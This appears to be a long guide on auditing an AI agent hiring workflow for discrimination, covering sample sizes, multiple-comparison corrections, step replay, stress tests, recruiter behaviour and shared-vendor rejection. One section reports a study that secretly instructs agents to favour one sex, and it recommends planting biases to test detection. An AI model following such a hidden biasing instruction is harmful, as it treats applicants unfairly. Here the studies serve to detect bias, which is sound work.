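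This direction is the opposite of what most name-swap audits set out to find, but it needs replication. The randomisation test shows that the ordering is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not identify which group is responsible, and each group had only five names. Two more hiring cells narrowly missed significance. White-male-coded names also ranked lowest in one, but Black-male-coded names ranked lowest in the other, which had the widest gap between group averages in the study.

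The null results also vary in strength. Haiku approved 93.8% of the borderline loan applications, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56.0% of the same applications and still showed no consistent group effect, so its result is stronger evidence against a large bias in lending. Morla and colleagues present their work as an instrument and a correction, and do not claim a general finding about AI agents.

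They also ran their software on a simulated model that deducted 25 points from Black-female-coded names, to check that the software could detect bias. The insurance company should do the same, because if its test misses a penalty that was added on purpose, finding no disparity isn't good evidence that the workflow is fair.

### How many cases the hiring example needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a disparity of a given size. For a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, a standard approximation is

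applicants per group = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

Suppose the insurance company wants to detect an impact ratio of 0.8 on its shortlist, with 10% of men and 8% of women selected. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 women and 3,200 men. Testing 200 of each per round would take 16 rounds, and the company would probably change a model or a prompt long before then. A single round has about a one in ten chance of detecting the disparity.

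The enquiry step is far easier to test because most applicants pass it. If 94% of men and 75% of women continue, the impact ratio is again 0.8, but about 53 people per group are enough to detect the disparity. This is a strong statistical reason to test each exit separately as well as the final shortlist.

Matched applications avoid the wait, but decisions still give limited information. If the company runs 300 applications under both a man's and a woman's name and the decision changes for 18 of them, at least 14 of those changes must disadvantage the same group for McNemar's test to reach significance. Scores can reveal more with fewer cases. Morla and colleagues recommend testing 36 applications in six versions, with three runs of each version, for a total of 648 calls. In their simulations, that design detected a penalty of half a noise standard deviation against one group 97% of the time.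 The smaller design they used for hiring, with 24 applications and two runs, detected it 66% of the time. A lower score doesn't always change the decision, so the company should measure both.

### Many comparisons and small groups

If the company makes 12 group comparisons at each of five exits, it runs 60 tests. Even if the workflow treats everyone equally, about three of them will fall below the 5% threshold by chance.

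The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold and flags that result and all those before it. For example, with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, Bonferroni flags only the first and Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four.

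The correction can change a conclusion considerably. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions before the correction and 10.6% after it. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%. They add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer.

The number of significant results also depends on which tests are counted together. Morla and colleagues changed their grouping after noticing that their original plan counted some data twice. Four cells remained significant under the new rule, compared with six under the original wording and three under a stricter correction. The company should decide which tests to count together before running them. If it already suspects that the seven-day deadline disadvantages women, it can make the test for that its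 only primary test and treat the other 59 as a search for new problems.

Intersectional groups make both problems worse, because there are more comparisons and fewer people in each. In the earlier example, a system shortlisted 12 of 100 White women and 8 of 100 Black women. The z for that gap is only 0.9, and detecting it reliably would take about 880 women in each group, or 44 rounds if 20 Black women apply per round. Counting more White women would shorten the wait, but no matter how many the company counted, it would still need about 360 Black women, or 18 rounds. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for groups of unequal size. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes tests that adapt to a group's size instead of using one fixed threshold.

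The four-fifths rule becomes unreliable here because it compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If six groups of 100 applicants all have the same 10% chance of selection, the group with the most selections will have about 14 on average and the group with the fewest about 6, an impact ratio below 0.5. The company can shuffle the group labels among applicants for the same job to see how low the ratio falls by chance. For the rarest combinations, matched applications are the practical choice because the company can create as many as it needs.

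### Reducing or sharing the queries

Morla and colleagues put the cost of a full run of 1,080 single calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20. Testing the whole insurance workflow costs much more, because each version of an application must compete against 399 others. An outside auditor may also face limits on access.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of queries an audit needs. The auditor starts with a large pool of texts for which the right answer and the group are already known. Two small models are trained to match the audited system's answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the system on the texts where the two models disagree most, and stops when their estimates of the gap are close.

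The gap here is the difference between groups in how well the system ranks positive cases above negative ones. The method needed 144 queries to estimate this gap within 0.02 on a hate-speech classifier with planted bias, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed occupations from biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The saving on GPT-4.1-mini was smaller at a looser tolerance of 0.05, where the method needed 148 queries instead of 212.

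The method suits an auditor who has good labels and whose queries are expensive. The insurance company would first need recruiters to judge a large pool of applications, and the repeated training takes a lot of computing power. The method also measures ranking quality, so the company would still have to check who gets the 40 places.

Auditors can also share the work, though this doesn't reduce the total number of queries. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), several auditors divide a fixed number of queries, with one checking gender and another race, for example. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), auditors keep their sensitive test cases private and exchange only the number of cases they submitted from each of two groups and the number in each group that received the positive decision.

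The auditors have to add up their counts before calculating a gap, because averaging their separate results can mislead. Biswas and colleagues tested this with open models that classified comments as toxic or predicted occupations. When 20 auditors held very different sets of comments, many of them found a gap in the wrong direction. Adding the counts gave the correct gap, but it also let a dishonest auditor make an unfair model look fair by inventing counts. The proposed defence gives less weight to an auditor whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. In the occupation test, it cut the share of successful attacks from 97% to 3%.

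Several insurers that use the same screening product could pool their counts in this way and learn about Black women's selection rates years sooner than any of them could alone. They should pool only counts from the same kind of job and the same version of the workflow.

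## Stress testing the whole workflow

A significance test can show that the workflow treats Thomas Baker and Tariq Hussain differently, but it can't show which step is responsible. It also covers only the conditions under which the company ran it. A disparity may appear only when the parser fails, a vacancy attracts twice as many applicants or a vendor replaces a model, so a stress test creates conditions like these on purpose.

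### Replaying one step

Component replay helps find the step responsible. The insurance company records a full run of Thomas's application, including every prompt, tool result, retrieved document and message. It restores the workflow to the point just before one step, changes "Thomas Baker" to "Tariq Hussain" only in that step's input, and reruns everything from there. Later steps still receive the original name, along with the changed step's output. Morla and colleagues define a component's disparity in much the same way but have not measured it for separate components.

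Rerunning a step can change the decision even when the company changes nothing, so the comparison needs a placebo. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use one to study why agents fail at simulated retail office tasks. They restore a failed run, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate. For the insurance company, the calculation is

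effect through one step = share of reruns shortlisted with the name changed there − share shortlisted with nothing changed

Suppose Thomas's application reaches the shortlist in 14 of 20 unchanged reruns, and in 9 of 20 reruns where Tariq's name replaces his at the scoring step. The estimated effect of the name change is −25 percentage points. Twenty reruns are too few to give a reliable estimate for one application, so the company averages over many applications. It can reduce the computation needed by reusing the recorded scores of the other 399 applicants, which don't depend on Thomas's name.

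To test the parsing tool, the company changes the name in the CV file and checks whether any fields come out blank or wrong. To test retrieval, it changes the name in the search query and compares the documents returned. Neither replay would reveal the effect of the old memo praising "unbroken service" if the document store returns it for everyone. To measure that effect, the company has to remove the memo and count how many more applicants with career gaps advance. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that also allows this kind of change. It can replace a tool's result, edit the history an agent sees, force or resample an action, or swap the model from a given step onwards.

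To test the enquiry agent's memory, the company changes the name or college in the request for old notes, then reruns the step with no notes. If some applicants do much better without the notes, someone should read what the agent retrieved. Ma and colleagues have a second agent inspect each retrieved memory and attach a warning if it contains a prejudice, such as a claim that mental flexibility declines steadily with age. An agent like this could help the company choose which notes to test.

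To test routing, the company changes the name in the record that the enquiry agent reads, holds the score fixed, and counts who gets a question and whose file the agent closes. It also needs to count the questions, because each one starts a seven-day deadline. Morla and colleagues measured how often Claude Haiku requested more information before deciding on a job applicant. It did so for 16.7% of Black-female-coded names and 8.3% of White-female-coded names, but their randomisation test gave a p-value of 0.78, so chance could easily explain the spread. Haiku never received any answers, so the insurance company can go further by giving both versions of the record the same scripted reply on the same day. It must also block real emails during every replay.

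### Checking that the replay is faithful

A replay is informative only if it restores the original situation. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots at 24 points in simulated tasks where tools failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added variation. Nine of the 24 restored runs diverged from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time.

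The five restored copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have suggested that the replay worked. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed every divergence from the original run. The insurance company should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the live run before it changes any names. A hosted model's answers vary even when nothing is changed, so its replays should reach each decision about as often as fresh runs do.

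Once the company changes a step, the two runs may diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's first choice and let it continue. The agent's next action matched the original run in only 28% of pairs. The company should compare the final decisions, because the runs' fifth steps, for example, may have little in common.

### Why the whole workflow needs its own test

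Replaying each step separately can miss a disparity. Suppose an application under the name Thomas scores 54 and needs 50 to continue. Changing the name to Tariq only at the extraction step lowers the score by three points, because the agent writes a less enthusiastic summary. Changing it only at the scoring step also lowers the score by three. Either change alone leaves the score at 51, so neither replay changes the decision. But an applicant called Tariq has that name at every step, so his application scores 48 and the workflow rejects it.

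It is also hard to tell how much each step contributed. Changing the name at only one step never causes a rejection, so neither step seems to matter. But if the company starts with Tariq's name everywhere and restores Thomas's at either step, the application survives, so each step seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each change contributes over every possible order of making the changes. Here, each step gets half. In a synthetic test with a known answer, Shah's tool assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two steps that jointly caused a failure, and almost nothing to a third. The company would still need the full run to discover the rejection.

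Theoretical work on simpler scoring and classification algorithms supports testing the whole process. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that components that are fair on their own can form an unfair system, and that apparently unfair components can form a fair one. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that fair stages can also produce an unfair result when decisions are made in sequence, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire.

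Competition between the remaining applicants can make the problem worse. For example, a first step might advance women and men at equal rates but always put the women in batches with the strongest men. If a second step then fairly picks the best person from each batch, both steps pass their own checks, yet hardly any women get through. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) prove in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that even two stages can be arbitrarily unfair when later decisions depend on who remains.

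The end-to-end test runs from the submitted CV to the recruiter's decision, with the name changed everywhere it appears. Component replays can help explain any disparity the test finds. The company should review them even if the test finds none, because two biases that cancel out today may stop doing so when one component changes.

### What happens when agents are biased on purpose

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bias in individual agents carries over to the whole system. The agents predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using one dataset of 395 mathematics students and another of 649 students of Portuguese. Wu and colleagues secretly instructed individual agents to favour either female or male students, and measured how the system's predictions changed. They held back a fifth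 of each dataset for testing, so the mathematics results come from about 79 students.

The first pipeline had only a prediction agent, which predicted whether a student would pass. The second added an explanation agent, which summarised patterns in the data for the prediction agent. The third added a conventional statistical model and a judge agent. If the statistical model and the prediction agent predicted the same outcome, the system used the statistical model's estimate. Otherwise, the judge agent decided. The researchers ran each pipeline with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus, using the same model for every agent in a run.

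Their measure, Favor Bias Strength (FBS), compares predicted failure rates with and without the biasing instruction:

FBS = (favoured group's rate without the instruction − its rate with it) + (other group's rate with the instruction − its rate without it)

Suppose the system normally predicts failure for 30% of women and 30% of men. After an instruction to favour women, it predicts failure for 20% of women and 36% of men. FBS is 0.10 + 0.06, or 0.16. An FBS of zero means the instruction did not change the gap between the groups. Because FBS measures only changes in the gap, a system that was already unfair can have an FBS of zero.

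With one agent and an instruction to favour women, FBS on the mathematics data ranged from 0.088 for GPT-5.4 to 0.387 for Gemini 3. The study's highest value was 0.497, for Gemini 3 in the second pipeline with both agents biased. In the third pipeline, biasing only the prediction agent had 74% less effect on average than in the second, which makes sense because the biased prediction counted only when it disagreed with the statistical model, which received no biasing instruction.

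Wu and colleagues say that biasing several agents together can have more effect than the sum of biasing each one separately. These are their results for the third pipeline with mathematics students and an instruction to favour women:

| Model | Prediction agent only | Explanation agent only | Judge only | Sum of the three | All three biased together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
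| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.077 | 0.103 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The joint effect exceeds the sum for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, but not for the other three models. For GPT-5.4 the excess is 0.033, which is within the estimates' margin of error. That leaves Gemini 3 as the only clear case, and on the Portuguese students its excess shrinks to 0.027, again within the margin of error. So the study shows that bias in several agents can combine into a larger effect than the sum of its parts, but doesn't support this as a general rule. (Morla and colleagues cite simulations of multi-agent credit scoring by Madigan and colleagues in which bias emerged that no single agent explained.)

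The direction of the planted bias mattered too. In the single-agent pipeline, the average FBS on the mathematics data was 0.246 for instructions that favoured women and 0.095 for those that favoured men. On the Portuguese data, the instructions that favoured men had more effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that models follow a biased instruction more readily when it favours the group that already does better in the data. The insurance company should therefore plant biases in both directions. Its own agents may never receive an explicit instruction to discriminate, so this test measures how well the workflow limits a planted bias, not how much bias the workflow already has.

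### A stress-test plan

The company can start with the 300 qualified past applications from its bias definition and create matched versions of each. It runs them under normal conditions, then again with one condition changed. In the plan below, the workflow fails a test under the "standard rule" if one version reaches the shortlist less than four-fifths as often as another and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, based on McNemar's test.

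| Condition | What varies | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer context | Cover letters, company values, salary and location details | Gap between versions, with and without the added context | Standard rule with the full context |
| Reworded prompts | Ten harmless rewordings, including requests for reasons to advance and reasons to reject | Gap under each wording | Standard rule under any wording |
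| Borderline cases | Applications scoring 45 to 55, or ranked 30th to 50th | Flips in each direction over five runs | Standard rule among these cases |
| Stricter selection | 20 or 10 places instead of 40 | Impact ratio at each size | Standard rule at any size the company might use |
| Dialects and translations | The same facts in another dialect, or translated from another language | Score and rank, compared with a standard English version | A consistently larger loss than harmless rewording causes |
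| Rare intersections | Combined signals of race, sex, age and disability | Result for each combination and for each signal alone | Standard rule for any combination |
| Missing data | One deleted field at a time | Gap between versions, and who gets a question | Standard rule, or rejection without a chance to supply the field |
| Tool failure | Timeouts, blank fields and garbled text | Final decisions by group | Any rejection that the failure caused |
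| Model update | Old and new model on the same saved cases | Change in each version's selection rate | Standard rule, or a significantly wider gap than before |
| One biased component | A known penalty against one group in one agent | How much of the penalty reaches the shortlist | A larger gap at the end than at the biased step, or a test that misses the penalty |

This plan involves many comparisons, so the company should correct for multiple comparisons and check that any failure recurs in fresh runs before acting on it. It should also hold out some applications while it adjusts the prompts. Otherwise, the workflow may pass only these 300 cases.

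Testing starts with richer context because Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias may fail in realistic settings. Prompts also need rewording because the framing of a question can change how strongly a model prefers an answer. *BiasLab* (2026) tested language models on opposite framings of the same workplace question and found that the models often rejected one side more strongly than they endorsed the other. A scoring agent might therefore seem even-handed when asked why an applicant should advance, but less so when asked why the applicant should not.

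Results for borderline cases change most easily. When Gao and Jiang replaced a single GPT-5.5 call with an exchange between two agents, the number of borderline applications that advanced rose from 8 to 50 out of 200. The number of strong applications that advanced barely changed, from 192 to 186, and no weak ones advanced under either procedure. The decisions to advance the extra applications were also less stable. Of 12 applications that only the exchange had advanced in three straight runs, 7 advanced in all three new runs, compared with all 24 that both procedures had consistently advanced. The study did not compare demographic groups.

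Stricter selection can turn a small difference in scores into a large relative difference in selection rates. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10, and one group averages 2 points less. If the company selects half of all applicants, the impact ratio is 0.85. If it selects one in ten, the ratio falls to 0.70, and at one in fifty it is 0.61. The ratio falls even though the scoring is unchanged, because the cutoff moves further into the tail, where a 2-point shift removes a larger share of the group members who would otherwise be selected.

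The company can test a smaller shortlist by sorting the scores it has already stored. It can't test a change to the cut-off of 50 this way, because the change would alter how many applicants reach the enquiry agent. Similarly, Gao and Jiang could apply new pass marks to the single call's stored scores, but they would have needed new conversations to test a different stopping rule for the two agents.

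For dialects, the company can ask someone who uses the dialect to rewrite the cover letter without changing its facts. For translations, it can compare the workflow's translation with a professional one. If a language model writes the versions, a model from a different family should score them, as Yashwant and colleagues recommend, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style. If good English is a real requirement for claims handlers, the company should test it separately and not let it affect the score for experience.

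A name may have more influence when a résumé contains little other information. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an older study in which biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when résumés contained only a name and a job title. Applicants who are returning to work after caring for children or just starting work often have short résumés, so a test that uses only full ones would leave them out.

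Tool failures occur at random, so if the parser times out for Tariq but not for Thomas, the difference in their scores is not evidence of name bias. The company should trigger the same failure for both versions, then check the live records to see whose files fail most often. A rejection caused by a timeout is an error even if timeouts affect every group equally, because the applicant did nothing wrong.

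If the company adds agents that look for bias, the stress test should cover them too. Pesare and colleagues propose guard agents that review a planned action and correct it or refer it to a person before the system carries it out. The system activates only the guards that a plan seems to need, so the test should include planted biases that might not activate any guard. It should also check whether the guards delay one group's applications more than another's.

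### Automated search for unequal decisions

People who write test cases tend to test for problems they already expect. Automated search can find others by generating many inputs, comparing the decisions for matched versions of each, and focusing on the inputs that come closest to producing unequal decisions.

The idea comes from software testing. A tester may not know the correct score for an application, but can still say that changing the applicant's name should not change the score. Checking such relations between outputs is called metamorphic testing. In 2017 Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced Themis, a tool that automatically generated inputs and checked whether a program's output depended on a protected characteristic. Later tools also tested inputs similar to those that had already revealed a difference.

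Language models are harder to search because their inputs are sentences and documents rather than a few fields with fixed values. *GenFair* (2025) describes earlier methods that created text at random, filled in templates or followed grammar rules. Its own method divides possible inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, alters examples from each class, and tests values on either side of a boundary. The insurance company could use it to test career gaps of 11, 12 and 13 months, in case an agent treats a full year differently.

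*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that writes questions with a placeholder, fills it with terms such as "male" or "female", and compares the target model's answers. The method then develops new questions from those that produced the most unequal answers. Simpler versions generated questions that were unrealistic or repetitive, or that could mislead the model judging the answers.

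For the insurance company, such a search could work as follows:

1. Generate 200 realistic applications and run each under two names.
2. Keep the 20 with the largest score gaps and those closest to a cut-off.
3. Change one detail in each, such as a job title, a gap or the order of sections.
4. Repeat until the gaps stop growing, and have a recruiter discard any application that no real person would send.
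5. Rerun the remaining cases several times, and compare them with harmlessly reworded versions.

The last step is essential because a search will find large gaps even when the name has no effect. If the gap between two scores varies only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the largest gap against Tariq in 1,000 applications will be about 10 points on average. Most of that gap should disappear when the company reruns the application. Gaps that persist show that the workflow can discriminate, and they give engineers specific cases to investigate. To estimate how often it discriminates, the company needs an ordinary sample of applications, because the search looked for the worst cases.

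### Testing the recruiter

The last component is the recruiter. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review is a useful safeguard only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks across 16 jobs. Each task showed a job description and five male candidates. Four were equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to help hide the purpose of the study. Names and membership of student or cultural groups signalled race. Participants had four minutes to choose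 three candidates to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants first chose without AI. They then saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations, and based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. These are the results for the eight high-status jobs:

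| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Estimated share of choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favoured non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

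Participants followed the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor tended to follow them when the bias strongly favoured non-White candidates. The university's article says bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. The paper describes this as a trend in which no single comparison was statistically significant, so the company shouldn't rely on such a test as a safeguard.

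The experiment may overstate how closely professional recruiters follow AI. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. Real recruiters may also have more than four minutes, and time seems to matter. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared candidate lists on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched manually produced lists fairer by gender than AI matching alone did, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. The two studies are compatible, since a person can choose fairly when searching alone and still follow a biased ranking.

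The insurance company can test its own recruiters with invented applications in a copy of the system, so that no real applicant is affected. It should tell the recruiters that it runs such tests, but not which files are involved or what is wrong with those files. The company randomly assigns recruiters to see no ranking, the normal ranking, or a ranking in which it has deducted points from qualified women or qualified men. It then records whom they select, whether they open the rejected files and how often they correct a planted error. If they restore 24 of 40 wrongly rejected men but only 12 of 40 wrongly rejected women, human review adds a disparity of its own. If they never open the rejected files, the correction rate is zero for everyone, and their review provides no protection against mistakes made earlier in the workflow.

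## Model diversity and shared models

The insurance company's tests cover only its own decisions. A rejected applicant will usually apply elsewhere, and the next employer may use the same vendor's software. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, could lead to the same people being rejected everywhere they apply.

Engineers sometimes combine models from different developers in a single workflow, hoping that each will catch the others' mistakes. This doesn't prevent monoculture across an industry. For example, every insurer could combine the same three models.

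### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence on shared screening software concerns older classifiers, not language-model agents. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. It supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

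Pymetrics assessed applicants using 12 or 16 short online games instead of CVs. The games measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications scored too low to be recommended. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who weren't recommended as rejected.

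With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues found the shortfalls when they tested each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
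|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 47 of 883 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% (39,986) | 14.74% (115,317) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The positions with adverse impact received a disproportionate share of each group's applications, so a vendor that reports only the share of positions would understate how many people the problem affects. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but these are shares of applications.)

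Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact against women in only 17 positions. But 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. The increase is partly due to a tougher benchmark, since the test compares Black women with whichever combination of sex and race did best in each position.

The games didn't include names, photos or colleges, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Sarah Bana, one of the new study's researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she guesses behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who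 has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the models learned from workforces that weren't very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation, but it does show that a vendor's fairness check during training is no substitute for checking results among each position's real applicants.

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment. Before the study came out, Harver had commissioned an outside audit of its Soft Skills Platform under Local Law 144, a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools (BABL AI, *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and employers, so complying with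 the law doesn't address their finding.

### Rejected by every employer

Systemic rejection is the rejection of one person by every position to which that person applied. Some of it would happen even if employers decided independently. Suppose someone applies for three jobs that reject 40%, 50% and 30% of their applicants. If the decisions are unrelated, the chance of failing at all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%. In general, for k jobs with selection rates s₁ to sₖ,

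expected systemic rejection rate = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Now suppose all three employers use the same model and pass mark, and it rejects 40% of applicants. Anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all three, so the systemic rejection rate is 40%.

Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendation. Among the 522 who applied to ten, 4% received none, or only about 20 people. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, about 3% of the first group and less than 0.02% of the second would have received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own selection rate, and the observed rate was significantly higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

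Forty-two models served more than one company, so an applicant could get the same score twice while believing that two employers had assessed them. But few applicants were scored by the same model at different employers. More often, different models used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt an applicant's chances throughout that period.

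For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a correspondence audit in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The companies used a mixture of human and automated screening. Because no two companies received the same résumé, the researchers treated résumés with the same name and other key characteristics as one applicant. Of the applicants with four applications, 28.9% received no callback, compared with the 33.3% expected if companies decided independently. With ten applications, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the results did not differ significantly from those expected.

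This comparison is not decisive, because the economists had made their résumés equally appealing. Real applicants vary, and that variation alone can produce systemic rejection. Suppose half of all applicants are weak and have a 70% chance of being rejected by each employer, while the other half are strong and have a 14% chance. The average rejection rate is 42%, close to pymetrics' average. Even if every employer judges each applicant independently, 24% of the weak applicants and almost none of the strong ones are rejected four times in a row. That is 12% of all applicants, more than the 10% in the pymetrics data.

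The excess could therefore come from shared mistakes, real differences in suitability, or both. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and say this affects their finding about systemic rejection but not the one about adverse impact. Bana recommends that employers regularly let a random group of applicants through the screen and see how they do, which would help separate the explanations. If the applicants the algorithm would have rejected do as well as the rest, rejecting them would have been a mistake.

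The researchers also tested whether the rejected applicants were unsuitable for every job. They had pymetrics run 939 randomly sampled applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only for positions that shared applicants with those they had actually applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter, so the number of applications needed to get an interview would be higher.

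Systemic rejection isn't always discrimination in the legal sense. An algorithm might reject someone everywhere it is used because of slow reactions in a game, and the law doesn't protect people with slow reactions unless a disability causes them. These rejections still harm that person, but discrimination statistics would not reveal the harm because they compare groups.

### From game scores to language models

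Game-based classifiers may behave differently from software that reads CVs. The study lacked race data for about 60% of the applicants, so it probably missed some adverse impact. Nobody tested whether the scores predicted job performance, and the researchers could not see whom the employers hired.

For language-model agents, the effect could be weaker or stronger. A pymetrics model gave the same answer every time, but a language model may score the same CV differently on another day, as GPT-6 Luna did. An applicant rejected by a language model at one employer therefore gets a partly fresh chance at the next, although a decision based on luck is hardly fair. Employers also write their own prompts and criteria, which could make their decisions differ more. But several vendors may build their products on the same underlying model, so an employer that changes vendors might still be using it.

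The insurance company can't measure systemic rejection from its own records because it doesn't know where else people applied, but a vendor that recognises the same applicant at several employers can measure it. The company should ask its vendor for the impact ratio in each position, the systemic rejection rate alongside the rate expected if employers' decisions were independent, and the name of the underlying model. It should also ask whether the vendor reuses an applicant's earlier scores, and for how long.

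### Debates between different models

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion between different language models changes their bias. Each system combined three different models from a set of ten, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all since replaced by newer models. Twelve systems predicted whether people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000, using 488 cases. Eight systems predicted whether German bank customers were a high credit risk, using 763 cases. Each profile stated the person's sex.

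The models debated in one of two formats. In the "memory" format, each agent saw what the others had written and suggested refinements. In "collective refinement", each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer after reading the others'. A debate ended when all the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, the last agent's answer became the final answer.

Madigan and colleagues measured bias as the difference between men and women on six measures, including accuracy, precision and true positive rate. They highlight these accuracy gaps from the income data:

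| Models in the system | Gap for each model alone | Memory | Collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

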